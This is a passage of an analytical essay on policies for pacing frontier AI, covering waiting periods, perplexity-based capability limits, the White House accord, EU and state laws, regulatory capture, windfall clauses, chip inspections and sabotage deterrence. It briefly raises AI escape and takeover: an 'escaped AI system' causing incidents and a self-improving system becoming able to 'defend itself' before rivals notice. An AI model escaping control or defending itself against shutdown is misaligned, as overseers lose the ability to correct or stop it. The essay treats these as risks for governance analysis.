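Risk reports and evaluators mainly give outsiders more information. Zvi supports both but doubts that risk reports will constrain companies much, because a company that wants to game one probably can. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy Californian law and has another "for real". The power to block training is much stronger and would cover models that a company never releases, which matters if the most dangerous use of a new model is building the next one.

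The effect of the waiting period depends on how much better each new model is than the one researchers use while they wait. If the new model would make their work *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* − *w*/*s* days, provided the next model takes longer than the wait to build. The table compares Amodei's proposal with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted and may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

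| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the table supports the comparison. The rule would hardly slow ordinary progress but would take effect once models greatly sped up research. A company might avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, so that no single model counted as much more capable.

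Critics think the wait is too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days add up to at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 90 days add up to at most about 18 months, or nine months if each model doubles the speed of research. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). By that standard, even the legal version would often fall short unless the agency extended it.

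Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. As described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would eliminate American companies' reward for building such AI, not just delay it.

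Any delay postpones benefits as well as dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The case for speed is strongest if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, a nine-month delay would then mean about 46 million more deaths, or nearly 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Even counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.6 percentage points.

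An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If a 90-day wait delayed each American model by 45 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a lead of six to twelve months would disappear after four to eight generations. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because of the danger that China could catch up. Amodei proposes protecting the lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access to data centres from China, and acting against distillation.

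These measures could give American companies time to be careful, but they could also make China more hostile. In the 2013 race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If export controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

### A limit on how intelligent models become

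Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how much smarter than people even a perfectly aligned superintelligence can become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what models do.

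Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

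*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a score of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be. This is an argument for a general measure, since people cannot write tests for abilities they have not thought of.

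But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It doesn't improve when a model reasons step by step before answering, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress without any new safeguards. Companies close to a limit would also have a reason to use their computing power on methods whose gains the score misses.

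Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently and test their models on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the head of Microsoft's AI division made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

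Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest applying the law to large developers instead of to models with particular characteristics. Thresholds such as the computing power used in training quickly become outdated, and a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. Their approach makes it easier to decide who must follow the rules, but a speed limit would still need some measure of when a company has to stop.

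OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law. Competition law is one reason to involve the government, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be illegally restricting supply. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Mark Zuckerberg has urged companies to police themselves without forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker.

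OpenAI has already given competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its scores. As in the race models, this visibility could help companies enforce an agreement, but without one it could encourage them to cut corners.

### What the rules in force cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment and to make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

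The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. Still, a bad report to an independent board committee would make it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about a problem. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary promises.

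The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Most of these duties apply only if a company offers the model in the EU, so they largely do not cover a model it uses only for its own research.

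California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

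| Rule | Use inside the company | Open weights | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signatories monitor models during training | Signatories' models, until release | None |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not covered | The largest models, once available in the EU | 3% of worldwide sales, or withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developer assesses risks and informs the state | Developer publishes a safety report at release | $1 million per violation |
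| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessment, testing and a waiting period | Testing before release | Ban on release, training or internal use |

California's maximum fine for a violation is less than the value of the model output that each researcher in OpenAI's heaviest-using tenth consumes in a year. It would not deter a company that expected to win a large market. The reports could still have an effect through customers, investors and courts, because a company that has described a danger in writing will struggle to deny that it knew about it.

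Rules on open weights can limit who has access only if they take effect before release. Even an EU order to withdraw a model would achieve little once its weights were public.

### Who would control the regulator

Many opponents of these rules suspect that leading companies want them for commercial reasons. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would harm start-ups. Such accusations describe regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks has since argued that if Amodei truly believes AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

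Rules can favour large companies. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it, while one with $50 million spends 40 per cent. California's $500 million revenue threshold protects the smaller company. Brivael Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei's rules would keep newcomers out is weaker for frontier models. Companies that train them already spend billions on computing, so compliance would be a small part of the barrier to newcomers.

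The charge that such rules protect the leading developer doesn't fit the waiting period well. The wait applies only to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so a follower still catching up could use its newest model at once while the leader waited. A leader seeking protection would benefit more from an expensive licence that every developer needed. Mandatory testing is closer to such a licence, and its effect on competition would depend on who paid for it and how long it took.

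Companies can also capture a regulator by making the rules too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Bullock calls Amodei's essay very good but predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers, so their approval might just make reckless development look safe.

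Two parts of Amodei's proposal would make this kind of capture less profitable. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every rule. A company that wanted weak rules to protect it would ask for the opposite. As a test, Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

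Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious worry, because officials could block a company's training to punish it for unrelated reasons. If the government could have stopped Anthropic's training during their dispute over military uses of Claude, refusing the Pentagon would have been much more dangerous for the company.

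A law could reduce this danger by publishing the thresholds in advance, letting companies appeal quickly to a court, and giving the power to an agency that doesn't buy AI. Licensed private testers would make it harder for officials to invent a technical excuse. Each of these protections also gives a reckless company more ways to delay a justified order, and delays matter more if AI is improving quickly.

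### Sharing the prize

Companies could make losing the race less damaging instead of limiting speed. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in detail in 2020, a company promises to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. It could also become legally binding before anyone knows who will win.

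In an illustrative version from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It gives 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would therefore give away about a tenth of them.

That may be too little to change how companies race. In the earlier example with two companies, promising half of the winnings reduced the risk of catastrophe from 67 to 49 per cent. Under the same assumptions, promising a tenth would reduce it only to 64 per cent. If profits reached 20 per cent of world output, the winner would give away about a third, and the risk would be 57 per cent. A windfall clause with rates like these would do more to share wealth after a race than to slow it.

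Owning part of a rival has a similar effect. If two companies each held a fifth of the other, the winner would keep 80 per cent of the prize, the loser would get 20 per cent, and the risk in the same model would be 56 per cent. Competition authorities dislike such arrangements because companies that share profits have less reason to offer customers low prices. Neither method has much effect on someone who wants power or fame, which are harder to share than money.

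Some proposals would reduce the number of competitors by having governments pool their researchers and computing power in one international laboratory, like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. With no rival to beat, its staff could spend as long on safety as the members allowed. But members might use what they learned there in secret projects at home, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have no competitor to check them.

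Members would also have to agree on who gives up what first. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy but would surrender its own bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A country with a lead in AI might refuse to hand over its best models before it could verify that its rivals had stopped.

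A company could instead promise to help whoever is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals kept such promises, fewer companies would compete in the most dangerous stage of a race, and the leader would have less reason to hurry.

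However, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, and companies in a race tend to distrust one another. Investors who had paid for OpenAI's chips would also press it to keep competing. Its promise to help would be more credible if an independent body decided when the conditions had been met and OpenAI had agreed in advance what it would hand over.

### Talks and inspections between states

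After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue between the two governments on superintelligence. Amodei welcomed both steps. A reporting channel could help a government tell whether an incident came from an escaped AI system or a deliberate attack, which might prevent mistaken retaliation. Neither step limits what anyone may train. The dialogue could lead to such a limit, but a government that was behind could also use it to gain time.

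A limit on training would require each side to know what the other's chips were doing. Inspectors could use sales records to estimate how many advanced chips a country has, and look for large data centres by their electricity use and cooling needs. Chips or data centres could also keep secure records of the computations they run, and inspectors could rerun small samples of those computations to check that the records were accurate.

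Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that they find none of the ones used for that run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the records are reliable and that the country cannot move the forbidden work to other chips when inspectors arrive.

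Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because random checks never include them. Suppose a hidden site contains a twentieth of a country's computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, in less than three years that site could match what all the country's chips can do today. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites over time. An agreement could last longer if it also slowed the publication of better algorithms, but that would be even harder to verify.

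Inspectors also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted business. Some training consists largely of running a model many times and rewarding its best answers, so from outside it can look much like serving customers. More detailed inspection would settle the question, but it could expose trade or military secrets, so a country may refuse inspections even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

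An agreement can still be useful despite these problems, because inspections only have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond, as in the model of firms that watch each other. A country with a one-year lead can tolerate slower inspections than one with a one-month lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If states cannot agree on inspections, threats might restrain them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence. The state might begin by spying and covertly damaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation already exists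 in rough form and that states could make it more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack.

This would reduce the expected gain from racing alone. In the earlier trust example, each side got 3 points if both held back. Suppose racing alone earns 4 points if it succeeds and none if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works with probability *d*, racing alone earns an average of 4 × (1 − *d*) points, which is less than 3 when *d* is above 25 per cent. Sabotage therefore doesn't have to be reliable to deter a state that expects a modest advantage. If success earned 30 points, *d* would have to be above 90 per cent. Deterrence is weakest against a state that believes superintelligence would be decisive, and this belief also makes a race most dangerous.

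The threat also has to be believable, since sabotage could start a war. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival gained permanent control. Sabotage would certainly stop the rival, but the state expects it would lose 30 points to retaliation. It should attack only if it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 30 per cent. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance well. A state that thinks it is 10 per cent when it is really 50 will wait too long, and one that makes the opposite mistake will attack when the risk was too low to justify it.

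Self-improving AI makes sabotage harder to time, because a laboratory might speed up its research by discovering a better algorithm on computers it already has. A rival might not notice until the new system could defend itself. The damage may also be temporary, because copies of the weights can survive elsewhere when a data centre is destroyed, and the researchers still know how to rebuild the model.

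Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and using inspections to reduce false alarms. But states that fear sabotage have a reason to hide their computing power, divide it among many sites or put it underground. Those precautions would make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would also make any later agreement harder to verify.
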